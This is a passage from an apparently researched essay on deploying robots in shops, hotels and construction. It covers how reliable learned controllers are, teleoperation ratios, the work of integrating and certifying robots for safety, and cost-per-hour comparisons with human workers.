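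| Peron and colleagues, 2025 | Mock supermarket, no customers | 724 items | 98.3% per item | The researchers | One intervention |
| DYNA-1, 2025 | One table, one task | More than 850 napkins | 99.4% | The company | None, according to the company |
| AGIBOT, June 2026 | Factory line | 17,625 operations | 99.99% | The company | Not continuous |
| AGIBOT, November 2026 | Open convenience store | 1,730 tasks completed | No figure reported | The company | Unclear |

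### How learned controllers fail in use

Most of the new robots run on learned controllers, including robot foundation models. These controllers can perform well in a test but badly on the job. Agia's Stanford doctoral thesis, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), gives three reasons: the real world varies without limit, conditions drift away from those in the training data, and errors build on one another.

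Suppose a robot reaching for a can ends up a centimetre too far to the right. Its training examples mostly show arms in the correct position, so it has seen few pictures like the one in front of it, and its next movement is likely to be worse. That takes it further from anything it has seen. A small error that a person would correct without noticing can grow until the robot pushes the can off the shelf.

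This is why noticing a failure early matters so much, and Agia developed two ways to do it. These controllers make a new plan before they finish carrying out the last one, so consecutive plans overlap. When a controller is working well, the overlapping parts roughly match. When they start to conflict, the robot is probably about to act erratically, and the monitor raises an alarm. That check misses a robot that consistently does the wrong thing, such as repeatedly wiping the same spot. To catch these failures, a model that processes images and text uses video to assess whether the task is progressing.

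Neither check needs examples of past failures, which helps when the worst failures are rare. But a monitor can raise false alarms, and each one stops the robot or calls a person unnecessarily.

Agia also worked on long chains of tasks. His method estimates the chance that a whole sequence will succeed by multiplying estimates for the separate steps, much like the formula pⁿ. It then picks the movements that make that chance as high as possible. Considering the whole sequence matters because steps affect each other. A robot can successfully lift a box by its sides, for example, but then be unable to shelve it because its fingers don't fit between the neighbouring boxes.

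Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *REVOLVE* that robots in real use rely heavily on people to judge whether an attempt failed, correct it and put everything back for the next one. Their system automates some of this work. A model monitors the robot, and when it flags the task as going wrong, it switches control to a conventional program that finishes the job. The system saves the failure and the correction and retrains the controller on both.

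The team tried this with one robot arm on four tasks: sorting workpieces, throwing away paper, pouring water and ringing a bell. After five rounds, the average success rate had improved by 18.5 percent, and people spent about 95 percent less effort on testing. The result is encouraging for work that repeats in one place, but the method needs a conventional program that can rescue each task. If engineers could write such a program for tidying any hotel room, the hotel would hardly need the learned controller.

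### Remote help and how far it stretches

Until robots can recover from failures on their own, companies can use teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely. Peron and colleagues showed that teleoperating a robot for the whole job makes little sense, because each robot needs its own operator. Teleoperation becomes attractive when the robot works on its own and a person takes over only when it gets stuck.

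The number of robots one remote worker can cover follows from a short calculation. Let each robot need λ interventions an hour, and let each intervention take t minutes, including the time to connect and work out what has gone wrong. If the worker can spend a share u of each hour on interventions, the number of robots is:

N = 60u / (λt)

The share of time the worker is busy, u, has to stay well below 1 because robots get stuck at random times and sometimes two need help at once. In the standard queueing model with random arrivals and one server, a robot's average wait is u/(1 − u) times the average length of an intervention. If interventions average two minutes, the average wait is three minutes when the worker is busy 60 percent of the time and 18 minutes at 90 percent.

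The table assumes two-minute interventions and a worker who is busy 60 percent of the time, so N = 18/λ. It includes Cartman, the robot that won Amazon's 2017 contest, which failed 241 times in 7.2 hours but needed a person only 10 times.

| Case | Interventions per robot per hour | Robots per remote worker |
|---|---|---|
| 125 items an hour, 98% success, a person fixes every failure | 2.5 | 7 |
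| The same, but the robot fixes nine failures in ten itself | 0.25 | 72 |
| 125 items an hour, 99.9% success, a person fixes every failure | 0.125 | 144 |
| Cartman, if a person had fixed every failure | 33 | Fewer than 1 |
| Cartman, with its own recovery | 1.4 | 13 |
| Stretch 3 in the mock supermarket, if a person had fixed every failed item | 0.9 | 20 |
| The same, counting only the actual intervention | 0.07 | About 250 |

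If Cartman had been unable to recover from errors on its own, it would have needed more than an hour of human help for every hour it worked. The two rows for the mock supermarket show a different problem. The robot failed on a dozen items, mostly without anyone stepping in, yet it called for help only once in almost 14 hours. One call is too few to estimate a rate from, and a low intervention rate can mean either that a robot rarely fails or that it rarely detects its failures. A shop would have to check the shelves to find out which.

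Japanese convenience stores are the best-known example of remote help in regular paid use. Telexistence, a Tokyo company, makes a robot that refills drinks fridges from the back room, away from customers, and handles little except bottles and cans. The news site Rest of World reported in 2025 that the robots were in more than 300 shops and that workers in Manila monitored about 50 robots each. When a robot dropped a can, a worker put on a virtual reality headset and used the robot's arm to pick it up. The robots needed help about 4 percent of the time.

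If that means 4 percent of the items, and each intervention takes two minutes, then by the formula one worker can look after 50 robots only if each needs help about once every three hours. At that rate, each robot stocks about nine drinks an hour, or a little over 200 a day, which is believable for a fridge in a small shop. A robot that failed just as often per item while stocking 125 items an hour would need help five times an hour, and the same worker could cover only three or four. The ratio of 50 robots per worker therefore depends as much on each robot's light workload as on its reliability.

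Each remote rescue also provides a recording of how to get out of a situation the robot couldn't handle, which developers can use for training. If the robot learns from these recordings, λ falls and each worker can cover more machines. It is unclear how fast this will happen in shops. The common failures will disappear first, leaving remote workers with the unusual ones that take longest to resolve.

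A remote worker also has only the robot's own cameras and gripper to work with. Someone in Manila can use a robot to pick up a dropped can in Tokyo, but a smashed bottle needs a person in the shop. A clerk at the till can clean it up, but a shop that hopes to run without staff at night has no one there to do it. AGIBOT's cleaning robot came across a full bin, left its route and went out of the door during the night shift, which was planned without a human manager.

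## What does it take to fit a robot into a workplace?

A robot can work reliably and still be useless to an employer if it can't get through the door, stops whenever someone walks past or needs a technician every morning. Integration is the work of fitting a robot to a site's layout, tools and staff routines, linking it to the site's software and checking that it is safe. Robots have painted in factories for decades but still paint few rooms, which shows how much integration matters.

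### Why robots paint cars but not bedrooms

Car factories bring the work to the robot. A conveyor carries each body shell into a closed booth in a known position, and all the shells of one model are practically identical, so engineers can program the spray arm's path in advance. The arm then repeats it for thousands of cars with hardly any vision. Spray-painting robots are much older than good machine vision. According to JLC's *Robots for Hire in Commercial Construction*, one of the first came from the Trallfa factory in Bryne, Norway, in the 1960s. It had only two joints and an adjustable spray head, and it reduced workers' exposure to toxic chemicals.

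A bedroom wall stays where it is, so the robot has to go to it. Repainting the room takes roughly seven steps:

1. Bring the machine and the paint to the room, by lift or up the stairs.
2. Move the furniture and mask the floor, windows, sockets and door frames.
3. Scrape off loose paint, fill holes and sand the surface.
4. Work out where the walls are and which areas to avoid.
5. Paint the walls and ceiling, which means climbing or reaching up.
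6. Paint the edges and corners.
7. Check the finish, touch it up, remove the masking and clean the equipment.

The robots now on sale do the fifth step. Some also do the fourth, and some do part of the third. Their makers market them mainly for new and commercial buildings, where there are no beds or flaking paint, but there is debris on the floor and other trades are waiting for the same room.

### What the robots on sale do

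Most of the claims in the table are the makers' own, as reported by JLC. The time for Canvas comes from Mobility Engineering's *Drywall Finishing Robots Accelerate Construction Schedules* (2025). Most interior walls in the US are made of drywall, or plasterboard, panels. Finishing drywall means filling the joints between panels and sanding them smooth.

| Robot | Work | Claimed speed | What people still do |
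|---|---|---|---|
| Legend | Sprays interior walls and ceilings | 200 square metres an hour, about twice as fast as a crew | Supervise (one person for two robots) and paint the 5% it doesn't cover |
| MYRO | Sprays interior walls | About 93 square metres an hour, ten times as fast as by hand | Set it up, mark areas to avoid, refill it, supervise |
| Okibo EG7 | Plasters, sands and sprays | About 93 square metres an hour, ten times as fast as by hand | Work alongside it and look after quality |
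| Canvas 1200CX | Fills drywall joints and sands them | About two days instead of five to seven | Operate it and work alongside it |

These speeds are hard to compare. Legend's figure implies that a crew paints 100 square metres an hour, while MYRO's implies that one person paints about nine. The crew would need about 11 people for the two figures to agree, so the makers probably compared their robots with different ways of painting by hand.

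A fast sprayer also saves less time than its speed suggests. MYRO's maker says the robot works ten times as fast as people but that projects finish only 60 percent faster. If the robot takes over a share f of the original working time and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project speeds up by a factor of:

1 / (1 − f + f/10)

Setting this equal to 1.6 gives f ≈ 0.42. On those figures, even a robot that sprayed instantly would make the project only about 1.7 times as fast, because the other 58 percent of the work would remain.

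Robots do best on large, plain surfaces. Construction Management reports that PictoBot, an earlier machine from Singapore, sprayed high walls in industrial buildings 25 percent faster than two painters, with one supervisor operating it. That is two and a half times the output per person, not counting preparation. In the US, Walls & Ceilings reports that the contractor Performance Contracting Group has bought more Okibo robots for building data centres, which have high ceilings and large open spaces. The company's innovation manager said the robots do the repetitive overhead work while skilled workers concentrate on quality.

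### The evidence from Singapore

Singapore has gone furthest in using these robots. Its public housing agency, the Housing and Development Board (HDB), has run ten trials of construction robots on its sites since 2023. HDB's *Trial of Architectural Finishing Robot at BTO Site* reports the best measured result, a productivity gain of up to 30 percent from a robot that sands, paints and skims (spreads a thin levelling coat of plaster). HDB (2024) defines this measure as physical output per worker-hour within the trade, so it is a better guide to labour saved than spraying speed. A 30 percent gain means the same work takes 23 percent fewer hours (1 − 1/1.3 ≈ 0.23). HDB, which wants contractors to use the robots, published this best-case figure partway through a two-year trial.

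Later claims are much higher. Southeast Asia Construction (2026) cited user data suggesting that one painting robot can replace up to 80 percent of the manual work. If that meant 80 percent of all painters' hours, output per worker-hour would be five times as high. The robots may have improved since 2024, but the 80 percent probably excludes much of the preparation and finishing.

HDB planned to bring in robots at about half of its new sites from 2025. In February 2026, Xu Xuping, who runs the contractor CTR Holdings, said that roughly half of new public housing projects were using automated finishing systems (Southeast Asia Construction, 2026). His category also includes robots for tiling and grouting, and a project counts even if people do most of its painting. Still, the robots went from first trials to deployment in about two and a half years. The government helped considerably by commissioning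 the buildings, running the trials and arranging contracts for cheaper robots.

The US is further behind. In January 2026, the equipment maker JLG bought Canvas, a drywall-finishing robotics start-up founded more than eight years earlier. A JLG executive described drywall installation and finishing as still largely manual, according to ENR's *JLG Acquire Canvas, Maker of Drywall-finishing Robotics Platform*.

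Even in Singapore the robots may spend much of their time idle. NovaBuild, which makes plastering, skimming and painting robots, has finished more than 160,000 square metres across 25 projects there, according to JTC's *Transforming Construction Sites in Singapore with Automation* (2026). At the speed claimed for Legend, one robot could spray that area once in 800 hours, or 20 working weeks. The comparison is rough, because plastering is slower and walls need several coats. But it fits the experience of NovaBuild's founder, Frank Mao, who attributes 80 percent of the problems to waiting and poor communication on site. A robot can't paint a room until the plasterer has finished, the plaster has dried and someone has cleared the floor.

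### The parts of integration

A robot first needs to know the shape of the place where it will work. The Nation's *Robots painting and laying tiles revolutionize construction in Singapore* (2024) describes a separate scanner that maps a flat before the painting robot starts. NovaBuild prepares its robots on a digital model of the building. MYRO takes 15 to 20 minutes to set up, including a scan of the room and time for the user to mark areas to avoid. Setting up separately in each room of a four-room flat would take 60 to 80 minutes, about as long as Legend's maker says its robot needs to paint such a flat. Okibo's newer EG7+ makes its own 3D scan as it works and doesn't need a building model or markers, according to Robotics 24/7's *Okibo launches autonomous, AI-guided painting and drywall finishing EG7+ robot*. A tile-grouting robot from the Singapore company Fabrica.ai uses a cheaper method,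 in which a worker marks the boundary with red tape on the floor.

Doors and lifts limit a robot's size and range. Legend is about 76 centimetres wide and the EG7 about 69, so both fit through ordinary doorways. The EG7 weighs about 360 kilograms, which makes even a single step a serious obstacle. To change floors without help, a robot has to call the lift, by pressing the button or exchanging signals with the lift's control system, and leave room for people.

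The robot also needs links to the employer's software. A shelf-stocking robot needs data on where each product belongs and what is in the back room, and a hotel-cleaning robot needs data on which guests have checked out and which have asked for a late departure. These links can fail even if the robot itself works. Some of the early faults in AGIBOT's Shanghai shop, for example, were orders that didn't go through.

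Making a robot safe around people takes more engineering. The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. Its first part covers the robot itself, and its second covers the whole application, including the robot's tool and surroundings. Even if the arm itself is safe, someone has to assess the risks of each use, because the same arm is far more dangerous holding a knife than a sponge. A separate standard, ISO 13482, covers personal care robots, such as mobile servants.

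One way to protect people is to keep the robot at a distance, or stop it when someone comes too close. Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, give the minimum distance S from ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that work near people:

S = v(r + s) + wr + b + m

Here v is the person's speed, w is the robot's speed, r is the time the system takes to react, s is the time the robot takes to stop, and b is its braking distance. The term m combines a safety margin with allowances for errors in locating the robot and the person. For example, a person might walk towards the robot at 1.6 metres a second while the robot moves at 0.5 metres a second, reacts in 0.1 seconds, and stops in 0.3 seconds over 7.5 centimetres. If m is 20 centimetres, S is about 97 centimetres. In a shop aisle two metres wide, almost every passing customer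 would stop the robot.

The other way to keep people safe is to make the robot too slow and light to injure them. Kim and colleagues, who put a soldering robot on a motor production line, calculated that the arm with more moving mass carried at most 0.295 joules of energy when it slowed to 70 percent of its normal speed near people. That is below the limits they used for a hand (0.49 joules) and a chest (1.6 joules), but well above the limit for a face (0.11 joules). They considered a blow to the face unlikely because the arm worked below the height of an adult's head, but that would not protect a child in a supermarket. Meeting the face limit would mean slowing the arm to about 43 percent of its normal speed.

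Uncertainty about the rules is also a burden. Southeast Asia Construction's February report quoted a Mr Onojima, who said that even when a construction robot needs no certificate, people on site worry because they have no explicit confirmation that it is safe. He proposed a working group to write a technical reference.

Somebody also has to clean, refill and repair the machine. Workers mix the grout for Fabrica.ai's robot, load the cartridge and fill the water tank. A paint sprayer needs cleaning because paint dries in the nozzle. Workers also need training, which makers can reduce by making robots simpler. In 2024, the contractor MCC chose robots that work with human assistance because they were easier to learn and maintain, according to another report in Southeast Asia Construction (2026).

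Liability may be the first thing a buyer asks about. If a robot sprays a window or hits an electrician, the maker, the installer, the contractor and the operator may all dispute who should pay. JLC names complex liability as one of the main obstacles for contractors, along with high upfront costs. Fabrica.ai deals with several of these problems by working as a subcontractor. The customer pays for the grouted floor, and the company looks after the robot. This makes the robot easier to adopt, but a start-up that handles integration for every customer will grow more slowly than one that only ships robots.

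### A year of work in a motor factory

Integration time varies enormously. MYRO needs minutes for a new room because its engineers solved most of the problem beforehand. Kim and colleagues, who work for the South Korean robot maker Neuromeka, give one of the fullest accounts of this kind of preparation. They installed their robot in the company's own electric motor factory in Pohang.

Machines already did most of the work on the line, but a person still pushed three power cables into each motor's circuit board and soldered them. The cables bend, the motors arrive at random angles, and the gap around each cable is only 0.3 to 0.6 millimetres. The team programmed a two-armed robot conventionally for the predictable movements and used learned controllers for the rest. The robot worked beside people without a fence, slowing or stopping as they approached.

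The robot made 108 motors in 5 hours 10 minutes, not counting stoppages. It succeeded in 322 of 324 cable operations (99.4 percent). If the two bad joints were on different motors, about 98 percent of the motors were right the first time. Each bad joint took about 47 seconds to repair. The robot needed 159 seconds per motor, or about 172 including pauses for people, compared with 141 for experienced workers.

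The robot stopped three times, once because solder jammed in the feeder and twice because the operator forgot to load cables. None of these stops was a failure of vision or grasping as such, though better monitoring could have caught the missing cables. The two bad joints occurred when a cable caught on the edge of its hole, then snapped in and shook, and the software registered it as in place too early.

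The learned parts needed less than 20 minutes of recorded data per task, but the whole system took more than a year of development and on-site integration. The team tried five approaches to inserting cables and four to picking up motors. Depth cameras were too imprecise, and learning by trial and error on the real robot needed constant human help. A fine-tuned version of π0.5, Physical Intelligence's robot foundation model, did worse at insertion than a conventional controller given the same small amount of data. The final system also depended on purpose-built equipment, including a clamp, controlled lighting and a force sensor under the motor that detected stuck cables. After the run, the team added checks for eight kinds of fault.

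All this work was for one workstation, and the engineers had the advantage of having made the robot and working for the factory's owner. Much of the software should be reusable, and they have already repeated the process on a different robot, adjusting its fixed positions, but a supermarket couldn't expect its staff to do the same.

Soldering had taken about half of a 319-second stage, and the team estimates that automating it nearly doubles that stage's output. But a motor takes about 3,200 seconds to make in all, so the factory's total output would rise by only about 5 percent.

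Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026), in *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, suggest that general models won't soon remove the need for such work. They scored 324 robot models against 149 industrial requirements, including safety, speed and cost-effective integration, and even the best met only a fraction of them. A language model did most of the scoring, which the team checked against experts' judgements. A robot model can fail many of the criteria because its developers never reported on them. Two of the three researchers work for Siemens, which sells conventional factory automation. Still, the result fits what happened in Pohang, where the conventional parts of the system made the learned parts usable.

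### Robot hotels

The Henn-na Hotel in Sasebo, Japan, opened in 2015 with robots as its main attraction. In early 2019 it dropped more than half of its 243 robots, which often "created work rather than reduced it", according to The Week's *Japanese robot hotel pulls plug on droid staff*, citing The Wall Street Journal. The Independent's *Japan robot hotel fires most of its 'annoying' robotic staff* gave the same figures.

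The chain's officials explained the problems in South China Morning Post's *AI fail*. Dinosaur and humanoid receptionists couldn't answer questions about local attractions or how to get to the airport, and people had to stand by whenever a guest's passport needed registering. Luggage robots couldn't reach every room and broke down when they got wet. An assistant in the bedrooms struggled with accents, and one guest said it kept waking him because it mistook his snoring for a command.

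A current language model would handle the questions and accents much better, and probably the snoring too, but it would not help a luggage robot get to rooms it can't reach. Hideo Sawada, president of the company that owns the chain, said there are places where robots "are not needed – or just annoy people". The company still planned to develop new robots and open more hotels.

The next attempt is in Shenzhen, China. In June, the service-robot maker Pudu Robotics and a local tourism company announced what they call the world's first "full-scenario robot-serviced hotel" (Pudu Robotics, 2026). *Shenzhen eröffnet weltweit erstes vollständig von Robotern betriebenes Hotel* (陈, 2026) reports that it has 44 rooms and quotes Pudu's technology chief promising service without human intervention. The title translates as "Shenzhen opens world's first hotel run entirely by robots", but the article describes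 a plan.

In June the partners had a signed agreement and a demonstration. At the signing ceremony, robots delivered drinks ordered by phone, carried luggage, used a lift, cleaned the floor and served coffee. In its account, Pudu doesn't mention a robot making a bed or cleaning a bathroom. A trial in selected rooms, with automated check-in and room deliveries, was due by the end of 2026, and further phases were planned towards 2030. Mira and Naomi (2026), in *China Plans First Fully Robot-Operated Hotel Powered by AI and Robotics*, give 2027 as the opening date.

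The project can avoid some of the Henn-na's trouble if its planners choose lifts, doors and floors to suit the robots before guests arrive. Warehouses built around robots already work that way. But we will learn little from the hotel's success about how long it would take to introduce the same robots into an ordinary hotel. Once it opens, the useful measure will be how many hours people spend cleaning each room.

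### Would humanoid robots avoid the work?

Supporters of humanoid robots argue that these robots could skip most of this. Buildings have stairs, door handles, shelves and tools sized for human bodies, so a human-shaped robot should be able to walk in and start working. The best evidence for this is Figure's test in 30 unfamiliar homes, which showed that at least some robots no longer need lengthy preparation for each new place.

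A human shape, however, solves only the physical part of fitting a robot into a workplace. A humanoid cleaner still needs information about which rooms are empty, and its employer still has to assess the risks, train staff, arrange repairs and settle who pays for a broken mirror. AGIBOT's humanoids on the tablet line also went through testing and adjustment before they reached 99.99 percent.

A wheeled robot can usually stop safely by cutting power to its motors, but a walking robot that loses power falls over, possibly onto the person it stopped to avoid. Robots don't need legs in many of these buildings, which already have ramps and lifts for wheelchair users. Wheeled painting robots fit through standard doors, and a spray arm on a mast reaches a ceiling more easily than a humanoid on a ladder would.

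Some potential buyers and sellers of humanoids have doubts too. Getlen (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Here. Commercial Real Estate May Not Need Them*, suggested that property owners might not buy them despite their curiosity. Pudu Robotics (2026), which makes humanoids, said in July that it builds different forms of robot for different tasks and uses specialised machines for frequent, standardised work.

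A humanoid's main advantage would be that it could do many jobs. A hotel with separate machines for floors, beds and bathrooms has to integrate each one, while a single robot that did all three would need only one map, one safety assessment and one staff training course. The hotel avoids that extra work only if the robot does most of the jobs well, which Figure's robots can't do yet.

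## When does a robot cost less than a worker?

Even if a hotel had solved every practical problem of using robots, it would buy them only if they cost less than its cleaners. Brain thought this would be an easy decision. In his history of the future, a humanoid robot costs about $10,000 in 2030 and does the work of three people who each clean for six hours a day. The owner fires all three and recovers the robot's price in four months, and the robot lasts for many years.

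His wage estimate was conservative. Three people covering 18 hours a day between them work about 2,200 hours in four months, so a saving of $10,000 implies pay of about $4.60 an hour. At the median US janitor's 2003 wage of $8.85 an hour, the payback time would fall to about two months.

But Brain left out the cost of fitting the robot to the building, maintaining it and paying someone to help when it gets stuck. He also assumed that one robot could do 18 hours of human work every day. Even if it never stopped, it would have to work at three-quarters of human speed to do that, and there would have to be cleaning to do all night. If the three cleaners all worked at lunchtime, when a restaurant gets dirty, one robot would have to be three times as fast as a person to replace them.

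### The cost of an hour's work

A fairer comparison uses the cost of getting as much done as a person does in an hour:

C = ((P + I) / (L × h) + M / h + S) / v

Here P is the robot's price, I is the integration cost, L is the robot's life in years, h is the hours it works each year, M is the yearly upkeep cost, S is the hourly supervision cost, and v is the robot's speed relative to a person. A robot that works at half human speed has a v of 0.5, which doubles the cost.

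Nobody yet sells a robot that does all of a cleaner's or stocker's work, so this example uses the prices of Digit, a humanoid that moves plastic boxes in warehouses. Its US maker, Agility Robotics, expects to charge about $200,000 for the next version, plus $20,000 for deployment and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*). Agility assumes each robot will last five years. Suppose a remote worker who costs $25 an hour looks after ten robots, which adds $2.50 to each robot's hourly cost.

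| Working time | Cost at full human speed | Cost at half human speed |
|---|---|---|
| One shift (2,000 hours a year) | $42.50 | $85.00 |
| Two shifts (4,000 hours a year) | $22.50 | $45.00 |

Wages make up about 69 percent of what US employers spend on staff, so a stocker or janitor earning the median wage of just under $18 an hour costs about $26 an hour in total. The true figure may be a little lower, since low-paid jobs often come with fewer benefits. The robot is cheaper in only one of the four cases.

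At full human speed, the robot breaks even at about 3,400 hours a year, or 65 hours a week. At half speed, it would have to work about 7,600 hours a year, or 21 hours a day with no days off. If an employer got the robot for free and ran it at half speed for one shift a day, deployment, upkeep and supervision would still cost $45 for each hour's worth of human work.

A low price doesn't help much if the robot is slow. Hardware for the robot in the mock supermarket cost only $5 an hour over its assumed life, but at a tenth of human speed, that comes to $50 to do what a person does in an hour, before any upkeep.

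If Brain had been right about price and speed, the costs he left out would hardly have changed his result. Suppose his $10,000 robot had Digit's deployment and upkeep costs and the same supervision, and did 18 hours of human work a day in place of cleaners who cost $26 an hour. It would still pay for itself in about three months. At Digit's price, payback would take 22 months. If the robot also worked at half human speed around the clock, payback would take nearly four years of its five-year life.

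The formula also leaves out some advantages of robots. For example, an employer who uses them doesn't have to recruit and train a replacement every time a cleaner leaves, and cleaners leave often.

### Why published estimates run from $2 to $50

Minevich and Chaddha (2026) compare several published estimates in *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?*, a commentary in Fortune. They aren't neutral, since Chaddha runs the venture capital firm Mayfield and they argue that robot companies should sell labour instead of machines. But their explanation of why the estimates differ holds up.

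The lowest figure comes from the consulting firm Roland Berger, whose *Labor for 2 dollars per hour* (2026) said a robot's running costs could fall to around $2 an hour "in the future". According to Minevich, this covers energy, software, network use and scheduled maintenance, but not the price of the robot. Roland Berger's *Humanoid robots* also acknowledges that there are "only very few productive use cases" today.

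The highest figures come from a securities filing. Churchill Capital Corp XI, a shell company, submitted it to the US regulator on 4 September 2026, before merging with Agility in November to take it public. Sankar (2026), an investor, calculates from the filing in *Agility Robotics* that a leased Digit costs about $49 an hour on a single 40-hour shift. Rojas (2026), in *A warehouse robot's sticker price promises $2 an hour of labor*, adds the deployment fee and gets $51. The $2 estimate in his title is less reliable, because his article is inconsistent about whether it includes wear on the machine, but his figures for Digit follow from the prices in the filing.

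| Cost per hour of robot time | Who made the estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| About $2 | Roland Berger | Future running costs, without the robot |
| $5 | Morgan Stanley | One robot does the work of two people |
| $10 to $12 | JPMorgan | Two robots do the work of one person |
| About $17 | Rojas | Leased Digit, 120 hours a week |
| About $20 | Minevich | Purchased Digit, two shifts |
| More than $35 | Press reports that Minevich cites | Early industrial use |
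| About $40 | Minevich | Purchased Digit, one shift |
| $49 to $51 | Sankar and Rojas | Leased Digit, one shift |

Working hours account for much of the spread, since the same leased robot costs three times as much per hour on a 40-hour week as on a 120-hour week. Speed also accounts for a good deal of it, and the two banks made opposite assumptions about speed. OODA Loop's *1 humanoid robot at $5/hour can do the work of 2 humans* reports the Morgan Stanley estimate, which comes to $2.50 for an hour of human work. Minevich reports JPMorgan's view that about two humanoids are currently needed to match one person, which brings its estimate to $20 to $24 for the same hour of human work. The banks' hourly robot costs differ by a factor of about two, but their costs for the same amount of work differ by a factor of eight or more.

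EMSNow's *Humanoid Robots Show Clearer ROI, but Commercial Success Depends on Effective Output* forecasts that robots will cost less than $5 an hour by around 2030 if industrial users keep them busy, but warns that an hour of robot time isn't equivalent to an hour of human labour.

### Payback on paper and in the warehouse

Agility has made a calculation like Brain's and estimates that a customer who buys a Digit will recover the price in about 1.1 years, according to 虎嗅网's *人形机器人公布价格与工时，但经济账尚未落定* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site. The company assumes that the robot works 120 hours a week and that each hour replaces one worked by a person who costs $30.50 an hour. The estimate leaves out the deployment fee and upkeep.

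Including those costs raises the payback time only to about 1.4 years. The number of hours the robot works each week matters far more. At 40 hours a week, Digit would save about $27,000 a year after upkeep and take eight years to pay for itself, three years longer than it lasts.

Agility's estimate also depends on Digit keeping pace with a person, and the company hasn't published how many totes the robot moves in an hour. The best clue comes from a warehouse that the logistics company GXO runs in Flowery Branch, Georgia, where Digits lift totes from mobile robots onto conveyors. 钛媒体's *人形机器人的第一份公账，Agility Robotics上市前夜的深度解析* (2026) calculates that they moved 100,000 totes in about 17 months, or roughly 196 a day for the whole site. One worker could move that many in a shift.

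If the site had leased only one robot, at $102,000 a year, each tote would have cost about $1.43 to move. A worker who costs $26 an hour and moves 50 totes an hour costs 52 cents per tote. But the robots' average throughput includes the early months and any time they spent waiting for totes, so it is poor evidence of how fast they can work.

Robots can also become much faster after they are installed. 虎嗅网 describes six machines from the Chinese company Robotera that sorted parcels at a China Post centre in Shenzhen. They had handled about 600 parcels an hour in the company's tests, but only about 100 at the centre, where the light was poor and many parcels were soft or oddly shaped. Engineers worked on them for half a year, and by the end of May 2026 the rate had reached about 1,200 an hour, which matches a skilled worker, according to the article. If each robot works at that rate, v has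 risen from less than 0.1 to 1.

The engineers' time counts as integration in the formula, and nobody has published what it cost. Companies have released prices for some robots and working hours or output for others, but according to 虎嗅网, no company has yet disclosed the price, useful hours, human help and savings together for the same project.

### What vision alone was worth

Some tasks need only a camera and software, with no arm to buy or repair. Svanberg, Li and colleagues, in *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), estimated how many of those tasks US companies would save money by automating. An MIT laboratory backed by IBM funded the work, and one of the researchers works for IBM. They proceeded in four steps:

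1. Find the vision tasks. They searched O\*NET, the database that Frey and Osborne had used, and picked out 420 tasks by hand. Checking that a tray holds the right items counted as a vision task, but operating a scanner did not.
2. Set the standard. They asked people who knew each task how accurate a worker has to be to keep the job, and collected nine answers per task on average.
3. Price the system. This included engineering, training data, computing and regular retraining over a five-year life. More accuracy meant more data and a higher cost.
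4. Price the people. They multiplied the number of workers in a company who do the task by their pay and benefits and by the share of the job that the task takes up.

If the system cost less than the people, they counted the task as worth automating.

Vision tasks made up 1.6 percent of all pay in US businesses outside farming. Only 0.4 percent of pay, or 23 percent of the pay for vision tasks, went to work that a company would save money by automating. The 1.6 percent figure is the stronger evidence against Brain's forecast, because even free vision systems would have taken over only that share of paid work. Brain expected much more because he assumed that robots would use vision to do physical work, while Svanberg and colleagues estimated only the cost of automating the looking and judging.

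Engineering makes up much of the cost. One study assumed that a system would cost $1,765,000 to build and $242,840 a year to maintain, or about $630,000 a year over five years, not counting data or computing. To break even, a company would therefore need to be spending at least that much on one task.

One example is a small bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year. They spend about 6 percent of their time checking ingredients, so a camera that spotted spoiled food would save about $14,000 a year. About 45 bakeries of that size would have to share one system just to cover the engineering cost.

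Even much larger companies have vision work that is not worth automating. A company with 5,000 employees is bigger than 99.9 percent of US firms, but it could automate less than a tenth of its vision work at a profit. At a company the size of Walmart, 15 percent of vision tasks would still not be worth automating.

Sharing a system among firms changes the result most. If one system could do a given task for the whole country, tasks accounting for 88 percent of the pay for vision work would be worth automating, and systems that each served a single industry would achieve most of that. Shelf-scanning robots already work this way, with one supplier spreading its engineering costs over many grocery chains. Svanberg and colleagues doubted that such services would spread quickly, because suppliers have to win over customers one at a time, companies may not want to share their data, and a system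 that works for one firm may not work for the next.

If costs fell by half every year, half of the vision work would be worth automating by 2026. If they fell by 10 percent a year, the share would still be below half in 2042.

### How far to trust the 23 percent

The engineering figures are the weakest part of the estimate. They come from a single project, which predicted trends in data over time and did not involve images. Changing one assumption at a time, including cutting engineering costs by four-fifths, never raised the estimate above 33 percent. With free data, free computing and a small engineering team, it rose to 49 percent.

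Two other weaknesses could move the result in either direction. About 40 percent of the tasks need more than 95 percent accuracy. The researchers had no cost data for systems that accurate, so they extrapolated from the costs of less accurate ones. They also had to rely on workers' rough impressions of how many mistakes an employer will tolerate.

They tested the estimate against real job losses. Their measures explained 10.9 percent of the variation in unemployment risk between groups of occupations from 2010 to 2020, while the best rival measure explained 10.7 percent. This is weak support for the estimate, because few companies used such systems for most of that decade.

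The strongest reason to think 23 percent is now too low is that general models have improved. Svanberg and colleagues assumed that a company would adapt a model to each task separately, and argued that general models were unlikely to replace these specialised systems, partly because progress in general models might slow. Free software can now outline almost anything with an everyday name, and a business can use one model to check the flour, the shelves and the fire exits. This spreads the engineering cost over many tasks, so the 49 percent scenario is probably closer to conditions in 2026. The original estimate uses wages from 2022 and computing prices from 2023, and there seems to be no updated version.

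Shops and hotels benefit less than offices from software being cheap to copy, because automating their physical work also takes robots. Once a model can recognise spoiled food, using it in another bakery costs little, but each bakery still needs its own robot to throw the food away.

### Low wages and small sites

In *Robotic Nation*, Brain expected pilots to be the first large group to lose their jobs to robots, possibly by 2015, partly because airlines pay them so much. The same reasoning weakens his forecast for cleaners. Cleaning and shelf-stocking jobs pay little because people can learn them quickly, so an employer saves less by automating them, even though they often require the skills that are hardest to build into a machine.

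The more a worker is paid, the fewer hours a robot has to work each year to break even. A painter's total cost is about $34 an hour, so a robot with Digit's costs that matched a painter's speed would break even at about 2,500 hours a year, compared with 3,400 for a stocker. Stockers' pay has risen 61 percent since 2015. At the 2015 wage, the same robot would have had to work about 5,800 hours a year, though it would also have cost less then because prices were generally lower.

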